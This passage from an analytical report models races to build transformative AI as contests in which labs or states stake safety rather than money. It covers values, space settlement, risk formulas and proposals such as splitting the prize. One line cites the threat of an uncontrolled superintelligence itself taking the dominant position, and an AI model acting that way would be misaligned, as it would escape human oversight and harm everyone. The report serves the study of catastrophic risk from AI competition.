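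Few people hold such views today, but *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, gives several reasons why they may become more common. The simplest is rising wealth. Most people have some preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as comfort, and others that are harder to satisfy fully, such as helping strangers. A poor person spends mainly on comfort, but someone a billion times richer runs out of comforts to buy and spends most of any further wealth on whichever preference has the slowest diminishing returns, even if that preference was weak to begin with.

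Suppose a cautious contestant, with utility of minus 1/wealth, also has a weak linear preference for some cause. At its present wealth, a unit of money spent on the cause is worth a thousandth as much to it as a unit spent on itself, so it gives the cause nothing. If it won a million times its wealth, it would keep about 32 times its present wealth and spend the rest on the cause. Against an identical rival, it would stake 96 per cent of what it owns, compared with a third if neither cared about the cause. A contestant's behaviour with ordinary sums may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in this race.

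Linear preferences needn't be altruistic. Forethought's examples include people who want ever more years of bliss, ever more blissful copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Forethought guesses that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the general population. If one person in a hundred were altruistic, nine in ten people with linear preferences would still not be altruists.

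Patience may also favour these values, because people who care as much about the distant future as about today save more and may have more children. Over time, they could control a larger share of the world's wealth. Advice from superintelligent AI might also lead people to adopt linear views after reflection. Forethought points out that slow growth in wealth or numbers matters little if people settle the major decisions early. A race for transformative AI might end long before patient savers had become wealthier than others.

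### The case for satiable values

Some values are satiable, meaning that a small part of the available resources almost fully satisfies them. They are at least as easy to find as linear ones. Most of what people say they want from the future, such as long and healthy lives, freedom, friendship, interesting work and the survival of their culture, would use very little of the endowment. Forethought describes an arrangement in which a majority with common-sense ethical views turns the Milky Way into its utopia, while total utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group then has nearly the best future it can imagine. Using Tomasik's figure of 100 to 400 billion stars in the Milky Way, the majority would be content with between one in 20 billion and one in 5 billion of the reachable stars.

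Linear values also imply that one should give up guaranteed control of the Milky Way for a one-in-a-billion chance of controlling every reachable star, since the gamble yields 2 trillion stars on average. Most people would find this absurd, which is some evidence that their values are not linear. A committed utilitarian can answer that intuitions about such numbers are unreliable, and I don't think either side can settle the matter with examples.

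Value might also have an upper limit for reasons unrelated to risk. Suppose what matters is that great art exists, that people understand the laws of nature, or that there is a wide variety of good lives. The first thousand worlds might add a lot to such goods, but the billionth might add almost nothing because it would mostly repeat earlier ones. Forethought takes such bounded views seriously and thinks it is appropriate to be highly uncertain about which view of value is correct.

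Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could draw an income of about $800 billion a year from their $16 trillion without touching the capital, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. One might expect them to give more if growing wealth reliably shifted spending towards altruistic causes. New technology may also create new personal goods to spend on, such as greatly extended lives or expanded minds. That would delay the point at which people gain little from spending more on themselves, but it could also make self-interested preferences close to linear in resources.

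Satiable values do not by themselves make a contestant cautious. A contestant whose utility rises in proportion to resources up to one galaxy, and stays flat after that, still wants vastly more than they own today. If losing would leave them with nothing, they act like a risk-neutral contestant competing for a prize of one galaxy, and will stake everything they have. They will stake little or nothing if they expect a victorious rival to leave them a galaxy anyway. Values that saturate far above present wealth reduce the amount staked mainly by raising the loser's share, which depends on what the rival would do after winning.

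Forethought notes that some views have an upper bound on goodness but no meaningful lower bound on badness. A contestant with such a view could be content with one galaxy, yet stake everything to stop a rival that would fill the others with suffering. Forethought also notes that on many views, even a small fraction of resources devoted to carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value.

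### A second race to settle space

Controlling transformative AI would be only the first step towards the cosmic endowment, because someone would still have to reach it. A party with a lasting decisive advantage could settle space at its own pace. But if several parties remained powerful, or the winners came into conflict, they might race again to settle space.

Launching probes would take little of an advanced civilisation's energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the Sun emits in somewhat under a minute. The probes could reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade and most reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. Since nothing travels faster than light, others might be unable to intercept a first mover's probes. A country or company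 that took the solar system's resources first could also turn a temporary lead into domination without attacking anyone.

Hanson has argued that such a race could be extremely wasteful. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up its resources and then launch seeds towards others. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists start with different aims, but after enough generations the frontier consists only of descendants of those who travelled at the highest speed they could sustain, because anyone who paused to enjoy an oasis has fallen behind.

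On average, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis at this frontier survives to settle another. Colonists therefore use the wealth of each oasis to replace themselves once, a little further out. This resembles Posner's free entry, where competition continues until nobody gains by it. Colonists also put great effort into making seeds tougher. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, making seeds twice as penetrating raises the survival rate to one in a million, and doubling their penetration again raises it to one in a thousand.

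Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry skip resources that take too long to exploit, so large quantities remain behind the frontier. The model therefore doesn't imply that colonists burn most of the endowment, and Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction they would burn. He acknowledges that he largely leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might use what remains. He also simplifies by assuming that colonists are risk-neutral and share the same preferences, and he names attitudes to risk and property rights as subjects for further work.

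A good argument against the claim that only the most wasteful colonists can win is that colonists who want to build happy societies can travel just as fast as those who want only to expand, and start building once they have claimed their territory. Their probes must already carry a vast amount of information, and an instruction to switch to building later would add almost nothing. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction against changes like the mutations that alter the aims of living things.

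The reachable universe is also finite, which limits how long selection can operate, whereas in an endless universe even the smallest difference in speed would eventually decide the outcome. Colonists with other aims would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reach, because there would be nowhere further to go, and they could cut back well before then. This reply assumes that the colonists will keep racing for billions of years without forgetting why, and that they can hold what they have claimed.

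### What the physics implies about waste

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, examines how much speed a group can buy with its resources. Suppose it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is then

v/c = √(1 − f²)

If the group puts half the mass into probes, the probes reach 87 per cent of light speed. Cutting that share to a hundredth makes them 15 per cent faster, at 99.995 per cent of light speed, but shrinks the fleet by 98 per cent.

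A small gain in speed might still be worthwhile in a race where the first to arrive takes everything. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion can leave a year late and still arrive first. A small lead in speed therefore decides the winner, as a slightly higher bid does in an all-pay auction, and contest theory would predict heavy spending by evenly matched groups. This competition eventually ends because dust and radiation do more damage at higher speeds, which sets a practical limit. Once both groups reach it, neither can gain a lead by spending more.

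Groups may compete for galaxies by launching more probes, each of which works like a lottery ticket. Suppose two equal groups each hold half a galaxy and compete for a second one, with chances proportional to the resources they commit. Under Tullock's formula, each spends a quarter of a galaxy, so together they use up half a galaxy competing for one. If they were competing for a billion galaxies instead, they could use up no more than the one galaxy they hold between them, or a billionth of the prize.

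The budget limit that applies on Earth also applies in space, but only to the first launch. If settlers then use up each new galaxy to reach the next, the losses can accumulate. The number of steps is therefore a central point of disagreement. Hanson's colonists travel short distances and go through many generations. Sandberg considers a civilisation that sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy and then settles the stars inside each one, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. He calculates that the mass of one solar system, converted into energy, could send more than five million kilograms of probes to every reachable star at about 96 per cent of light speed.

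A group that delays its launch can sometimes arrive first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sets off at 83 per cent of light speed for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival, limited to 55 per cent, would need 361 years. If the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches a faster fleet, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must gather for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars first.

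If both sides can see what the other has, the richer group can match every launch with a faster one and take all the targets. The weaker side might then give up, much as a contestant with a lower valuation often does in an all-pay auction. Secrecy makes the race use up more resources, because the weaker side can hope to surprise its rival with a few very fast probes aimed at the best targets.

Sandberg concludes that powering a fast expansion would use a very small share of the resources it could reach. But he warns that conflict could cause enormous losses, because civilisations that fear losing their resources may use them too early. He estimates that the loss could reach a factor of 10^30, assuming that resources are worth far more in the distant future. This assumption usually rests on the idea that a colder universe would allow much more computation from the same energy. Without it,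 the estimated loss would be much smaller.

Sandberg's optimistic conclusion also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, since its owners could destroy the resources before surrendering them. If attack were easier than defence, groups would have to keep spending on weapons long after the last launch. Agreement would be harder still with a group that valued expansion for its own sake, because it would want the expansion that everyone else considered wasteful. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate. I think Sandberg's physics is a good reason to doubt that speed alone would consume most of the endowment, but it doesn't rule out ruinous conflict.

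### What a delay costs

If the universe is slipping out of reach, one might think that everyone should hurry regardless of rivals. The loss is large in absolute terms. Sandberg puts the limit of the reachable region at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15.4 billion light-years. For probes that travel close to the speed of light, each year of waiting brings this limit about one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the fraction lost each year is

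3 / 15.4 billion ≈ 1 / 5 billion

With 2 × 10^21 stars in the region, that comes to about 400 billion stars a year, or over 12,000 a second. Stars also burn fuel before anyone can use it, but a star like the Sun burns only about a ten-billionth of its lifetime supply each year.

Waiting ten years loses only about two parts in a billion of the endowment. Counting only the galaxies that cosmic expansion puts out of reach, a person with linear values who doesn't discount the future should accept a delay of about 50 million years if it reduced the chance of losing the whole endowment by one percentage point. Someone with satiable values would usually have even less reason to hurry, since the galaxies lost at the edge would add almost nothing to what they want.

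Delay matters more to people who want the benefits for themselves. Someone who dies during a ten-year pause loses whatever longer life or greater wealth the technology would have given them, and resources from distant galaxies can't make up for that. Such a person has to weigh the chance of dying before the technology arrives against the danger of rushing it. Delay also matters more to people who heavily discount the future.

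For a patient contestant with linear values, each year of delay loses only a five-billionth of the endowment to the expansion of the universe, but arriving after a hostile rival may lose nearly all of it, so the rival is the main reason to hurry. If the contest consumed only money, the winner would still have almost the whole endowment, but contestants can also move faster by taking risks with the endowment itself.

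## When contestants pay with safety instead of money

Two rivals who burned the whole solar system in a race for the cosmic endowment would use up one of its 2 × 10^21 stars. If the winner instead took a 1 per cent chance of making the endowment worthless to everyone, the expected loss would be 2 × 10^19 stars. A given chance of catastrophe reduces the expected value of any prize by the same fraction, however large the prize. Budgets don't limit this risk, because a poor lab can skip a safety test as easily as a rich one and saves money by doing so.

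A catastrophe here is an outcome that leaves no contestant with the prize. The usual example with AI is loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a superintelligence beyond human control might itself take the dominant position the states were competing for.

### A model with two contestants

The following model, which is original to this report, is a Tullock contest in which two equal contestants stake safety instead of money. Each chooses a risk q, the probability that its technology causes a catastrophe if it wins. Accepting more risk lets a contestant move faster, so its chance of winning is its share of the total risk, with each risk raised to the power r. If r = 1 and one lab accepts a risk of 10 per cent while its rival accepts 5 per cent, the first lab has a two-in-three chance of winning. Only the winner deploys its technology, so only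 the winner's risk matters, but a catastrophe ruins both. A contestant's payoff is 1 if it wins without a catastrophe, the loser's share s if its rival wins without one, and 0 if there is a catastrophe.

A contestant that takes risk q, faces a rival with risk k and wins with probability p can expect

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − k)s

Suppose both take the same risk q and one of them considers a little more. Each extra unit of risk raises its chance of winning by r/(4q), and winning instead of losing is worth (1 − q)(1 − s). The extra risk also makes a catastrophe more likely in the half of all races that this contestant wins, which costs it 1/2 per unit. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

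r(1 − q)(1 − s)/(4q) = 1/2, so q/(1 − q) = r(1 − s)/2

The table shows the resulting chance of a catastrophe.

| Loser's share | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 33% |

With r = 1 and a loser's share of 0, each contestant takes a 33 per cent risk and can expect a third of the prize. If one lowered its risk to 20 per cent or raised it to 50 per cent while the other stayed at 33, it could expect only 30 per cent of the prize. If both took no risk and tossed a coin for the prize, each could expect half of it.

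The size of the prize doesn't appear in the formula. Making all three outcomes a million times larger multiplies both the gain and the loss from extra risk by a million, so the best choice stays the same. Two firms competing for a billion-dollar market will therefore take the same risk as two factions competing for the cosmic endowment, if r and s are the same. A larger prize can still raise the risk indirectly, by lowering the loser's share. A loser who keeps only its present wealth has a share of 0.5 if the prize equals that wealth, and almost 0 if the prize is a million times larger. At r = 1, this change raises the risk from 20 to 33 per cent, and any further growth of the prize adds almost nothing.

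When r is above 2, a money contest between two equals has no stable pair of fixed outlays, but the safety model has an equilibrium in fixed choices at every r. A contestant's own recklessness does it no harm if it loses, so it never has a reason to drop out. As r grows, the risk approaches 100 per cent for any loser's share below 1. If the more reckless contestant always won, each would gain by being slightly more reckless than the other, at every level short of certain disaster.

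A contestant also does best to take more risk when its rival does. With r = 1 and a loser's share of 0, the best reply rises from a 23 per cent risk to 38 per cent as the rival's risk rises from 10 per cent to 60 per cent. In a money contest, by contrast, a contestant does best to cut back when its rival spends far more than the equilibrium amount. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players in their AI race experiment tended to take risks after a rival had done so, which would be a sensible response in this model.

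The percentages depend on an untested assumption that only the ratio between the two risks affects who wins. A lab that accepts a 0.2 per cent risk against a rival's 0.1 per cent then has the same advantage as one that accepts 40 per cent against 20. Some small risk is therefore always worth taking for any contestant that cares who wins. The model is more useful for understanding what makes rivals reckless than for estimating the danger of any real race.

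### When risk aversion helps

If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, a contestant takes the same 33 per cent risk as a risk-neutral one, however risk-averse it is. There are then only two outcomes, a safe victory and everything else. As long as a contestant assigns a higher utility to a safe victory, it maximises its expected utility by maximising the chance of one, p(1 − q). Risk aversion lowered spending in money contests because contestants gave up certain wealth for a gamble, but a contestant who stakes only safety gives up no wealth in advance.

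A loser who keeps something creates a third outcome, and the shape of the utility function determines how good that outcome is. The equilibrium formula still holds if s is the loser's share in utility:

s = [u(losing) − u(catastrophe)] / [u(winning) − u(catastrophe)]

With square-root utility, a quarter of the resources is half as good as all of them. Two contestants who expect the other to leave them a quarter will each take a risk of 20 per cent at r = 1, compared with 27 per cent if their values are linear.

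The next table compares three kinds of contestant at r = 1. Satiable contestants have utility proportional to x/(x + 0.01), where x is their fraction of the endowment, so they get half their maximum utility from about 1 per cent of it.

| Resources left to the loser | Linear values | Square root | Satiable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1% | 33% | 31% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 25% | 4% |
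| 50% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |

Satiable values make a race much safer, but only if each side expects the other to leave it something. If each expects a winning rival to leave it a tenth of the endowment, satiable contestants take about an eighth of the risk that contestants with linear values do. If each expects the other to take everything, they take as much risk as contestants with linear values.

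Some contestants may consider a rival's victory worse than a catastrophe, for example because they expect the rival to fill the universe with suffering. Their loser's share, s, is then negative. At s = −1, where a rival's victory is as bad as their own would be good, they take a 50 per cent risk at r = 1.

One such opponent, or merely one that cares only about winning, can make a contented contestant reckless too. Suppose one faction has a loser's share of 0 and the other has 0.9. Two contented factions would each take a risk of 5 per cent. Against the hostile faction, the contented one takes a risk of 13 per cent, the hostile one takes 25 per cent, and the overall chance of a catastrophe is 21 per cent. The contented faction would not much mind its rival's goals, but the rival's carelessness reduces the value of a rival victory to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.67, compared with 0.87 for its own. Its stake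 in winning has roughly doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2, and much of the added risk comes from trying to keep a more dangerous rival from winning.

### Why the ceiling on dissipation fails

Risk-neutral contestants in a money contest can't on average spend more than the prize is worth, because anyone who expected a loss would stay out. But when the risk is shared, a contestant who stays out can still be harmed.

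Suppose two states value their present position at 90. Winning the race would raise this to 100, a rival's victory would leave it at 90, and a catastrophe would reduce it to 0. The loser's share is 0.9, and at r = 2 each state takes a risk of 9.1 per cent. Without a catastrophe, each would have 95 on average, so each can expect 0.909 × 95 = 86.4. Both would have been better off without the technology, at 90. Yet each state is right to race, given what the other is doing. A state that took no risk would always lose, and its rival's risk would still apply to it, so it could expect only 0.909 × 90 = 81.8.

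The two states would have had 190 between them after a race without risk. They lose 9.1 per cent of this, or 17.3, in competing for an advantage of 10. Their dissipation rate, measured against the stake of 10, is therefore 173 per cent. In general, the rate is

r(1 + s) / (2 + r(1 − s))

| Loser's share | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 214% |
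| 0.9 | 90% | 173% | 633% |

A higher loser's share reduces the chance of a catastrophe but raises the loss relative to the stake. Contestants with less to gain from winning take smaller risks, but each risk also endangers everything they would have kept after losing. Money contests don't have this added danger, because a firm that lobbies for a licence risks only what it spends on lobbying.

These figures leave out everyone who isn't in the race. A person in a third country faces the same 9.1 per cent risk as the two states and may gain nothing whichever state wins. If people outside the race have as much to lose as the contestants do, most of the expected loss falls on them because there are more of them.

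A state that withdrew openly could do better than one that secretly took no risk. With nobody left to beat, its rival could win with almost no risk, so the state that withdrew would keep its 90 instead of expecting 86.4 from the race. In this model, conceding publicly is better than racing whenever r × s is greater than 1. Contestants therefore have the most reason to give up the most decisive contests, provided that losing is tolerable. But each state would prefer the other to concede, and the argument fails if the remaining contestant keeps taking risks out of haste or carelessness.

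In 1942 physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. His loser's share was therefore close to 1. He later decided to stop the project only if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers later did choose a wrong one, treating an ingredient of a hydrogen bomb's dry fuel as nearly inert. In 1954 the first American test of a bomb with such fuel yielded about two and a half times what they had calculated.

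### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Formal work on AI races of this kind began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI fails, every team gets 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e (the loser's share), where e is the teams' enmity.

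The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that with a higher μ, firms probably sacrifice a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three assumptions about what teams know. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all n teams choose the same level of safety t. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and a win instead of a loss is worth te. The lower safety costs it d/n, because it wins one race in n. The two balance at t = μ/(en), which gives

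chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

If teams know everyone's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads the second team by D and chooses safety t, the probability that its AI avoids disaster. The second team could draw level by choosing safety t − D, and its expected payoff would be t − D if it then won. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is t(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore try to overtake unless the leader's safety is at most D/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, so its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

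The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding more teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information also makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind will be less careful to stay ahead. Teams without this information have neither reason to take risks.

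Knowing other teams' capabilities sometimes lowers the danger. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the danger is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent if they know everyone's. Adding teams can also lower the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

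These results concern information about capabilities in a race where each team makes a single choice, so they don't imply that secrecy is safer in general. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can react to each other over time, Fudenberg and Koh find that being able to see a rival stop helps firms stop together.

Perfect safety is possible in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a small cut in safety gives a team only a small advantage, which may not be worth having when differences in skill are large. In the Tullock version, somebody always takes some risk. Which model is closer to a real race depends on how much time a lab saves by accepting the first percentage point of risk, and that can't be determined from either model.

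### Whose risk counts

In the models so far, a loser's recklessness does no harm. This assumption is reasonable if the winner deploys first and prevents anyone else from deploying a dangerous system. But if several developers deploy powerful systems at about the same time, any of them might cause the catastrophe.

Polborn models a contest in which each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and the chance of winning follows Tullock's formula. If the least restrained player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone is destroyed. Any player more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all players are therefore equally reckless, and how much restraint is possible depends only on the player who values victory most. Complete recklessness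 is always an equilibrium too, since no player can reduce the danger alone.

Polborn's example, in which each loosening of restrictions adds the same amount of risk, is easy to compare with this reference's model. For two equal players in the safest equilibrium, the formula in terms of the loser's share is

q/(1 − q) = r(1 − s) / (2(1 + s))

At r = 1, it gives a risk of 33 per cent for a loser's share of 0, 14 per cent for 0.5 and 3 per cent for 0.9. When only the winner's risk counted, the figures were 33, 20 and 5 per cent. In Polborn's model, a player that takes more risk than its rival endangers itself even in the races it loses, so it has more reason to hold back if losing would be bearable.

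The effect of extra contestants also depends on which assumption is used. When only the winner's risk counts, the odds of catastrophe with n contestants are r(1 − s)(n − 1)/n. At r = 1 and s = 0, the risk rises from 33 per cent with two contestants to 47 per cent with ten, because each contestant is less likely to win and so worries less about what would happen if it did. Under the other assumption, Polborn finds that two players are the worst case, as long as they value victory no more than they fear catastrophe. With many rivals, an extra step towards recklessness is less likely to win the contest but just as likely to kill the player.

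That condition corresponds to a loser's share of at least 0.5. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, Polborn's formula gives the same odds as the winner-only model, and extra players make the race more dangerous in both. The number of contestants itself matters less than what a loser expects to keep.

Even people who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win can end up in great danger. Polborn considers players who value victory a tenth as much as they fear being destroyed. When r, which measures how decisive the contest is, equals 3, the formula gives two such players a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe, and ten players 3 per cent. Raising r to 30 while keeping the players' values the same increases these figures to 42 and 21 per cent.

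Risks may also add up across developers. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own hazard to a common total and bears only part of the harm that its hazard causes.

### Racing for something that nobody should want

In the models above, safety makes contestants slower or weaker, but they have no budget to divide. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) split scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

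When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom if it arrives. Competition thus raises the risk without raising total spending. This result agrees with the winner-only model but disagrees with Polborn's earlier model in the cases where having two players was worst.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that wins, yet firms still race. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

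A calculation with numbers not taken from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe victory is worth 10 to a firm, doom is worth −100, and AGI brings doom with a probability of 20 per cent whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the firm, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival builds AGI, the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, which is worth −20. So if somebody is going to build AGI, the firm would rather do it itself.

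Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they might as well take part and hope to win. The article also suggests that the model explains why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology, and why they might sincerely support rules that bind everyone.

The argument also requires that AGI would probably arrive without the firm. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive if the firm enters, and the firm would win half the time. Entering is then worth 0.5 × (−12) + 0.5 × (−20) = −16. If the firm's rival has only a 40 per cent chance of succeeding alone, staying out is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8, which is better. The firm should enter only if its rival has at least an 80 per cent chance of succeeding without it. The case for entering therefore depends on a factual claim,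 that someone else would build the technology anyway. An executive's claim to this effect is least plausible when the firm is well ahead or its discoveries help its rivals.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can then do more safety work as well as more capability research. A budget limit can therefore raise or lower dissipation when contestants compete by sacrificing safety, whereas in a money contest it can only cap the loss.

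### Does a worse catastrophe deter contestants?

In the two-contestant model, making the catastrophe worse lowers the risk without stopping the race or reducing the expected harm. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −9. Only the differences between the outcomes matter, so this is the same as a loser's share of 0.9, and at r = 1 the risk is 4.8 per cent. If the catastrophe is worth −99, the risk falls to 0.5 per cent. The catastrophe is eleven times as bad but the risk is almost ten times lower, so the average harm to each contestant stays at about half of what it would gain by winning.

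*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states that can only race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and allows the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe victory. If that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is smaller, each might pause only if it trusted the other to do so, or the leader might pause while the laggard raced to catch up.

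A simplified version shows where trust matters. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins unless there is a catastrophe. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. It does better to keep pausing if C is more than about 2.3 times the value of victory. If losing is worth 0.3, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

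If the rival is certain to race, the same state can expect 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and −0.15C from pausing. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. Tan (2025) builds a model around this cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and in that model higher stakes never deter contestants. The hopeful and gloomy results are compatible because a worse catastrophe gives states a reason to keep to a pause that others are keeping, but little reason to pause alone if that would not reduce the danger.

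In the full model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely, and a high enough cost can make it pause even if its rival races. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a paused state can still win.

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms watch each other continuously and can stop at any time. A firm continues while the proportional rise in its future profits exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of progress. Suppose that a unit of progress makes the market 10 per cent more valuable. If two equally advanced firms can't take customers from each other, neither will go past the point where the hazard reaches 10 per cent per unit. If a small lead also raises a firm's market share at a rate of 50 per cent per unit, the limit rises to 60 per cent. Both firms may therefore accept six times the hazard, even though any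 customers one gains this way come entirely from the other.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. If profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, keeping pace with safety gives them growth of 10 per cent a year, so both are better off doing so if racing carries an effective hazard of more than 10 per cent a year. Of these two patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only keeping pace is when it is high. In between, both are equilibria, so two firms that would each prefer to slow down may race because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but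 does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

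## Which changes to the contest reduce the loss

Governments, or the rivals themselves, could reduce the loss from a race by changing how much the loser receives, how fast anyone may go, how much a lead helps, or what rivals know about each other. Most of these changes stop working if a rival can break the rules unnoticed.

### Splitting the prize

Giving the loser part of the prize raises the loser's share, so there is less to gain by winning. Tan calculates how large a share would be enough. In his model, two players can deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Deploying costs the first player I. With probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, the AGI is safe and worth V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. If the AGI is safe, the follower receives a fraction S of its value and the leader keeps the rest. Their expected payoffs are

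leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better than following once V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). But leading has a positive expected value only once V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where a player deploys even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

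Suppose AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each player 200. If safe AGI is worth 50 to the leader and nothing to the follower, the leader's expected payoff is 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 and the follower's is −40, so each player would rather lead.

Neither player would lose anything if nobody deployed, but Tan's comparison leaves this possibility out because it assumes that the rival is already accelerating. He also lets the value of AGI change at random over time, as in models of when to invest, but derives both thresholds from the payoffs at a single moment. The model therefore describes the last stage of a race, between players who have given up on a pause, and is weak evidence about whether they could have agreed on one earlier.

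The follower's share that closes the gap is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

At this share, the leader and the follower break even at the same value of V, so neither wants to deploy before deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and varies the cost of a catastrophe. The two middle columns assume that the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Leading beats following if V is above | Leading has a positive value if V is above | Follower's share that closes the gap |
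|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22% |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12.5 | 512.5 | 49% |

The worse a catastrophe would be, the closer the required share comes to one half. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to redistribute the gains from AGI, but does not explain who would enforce it. This is a serious gap because the winner in his model dominates everyone else. If both sides promise to hand over half, and each has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the expected share is only 30 per cent. With safe AGI worth 50, leading is then worth −22 and following −28, so both still want to deploy first.

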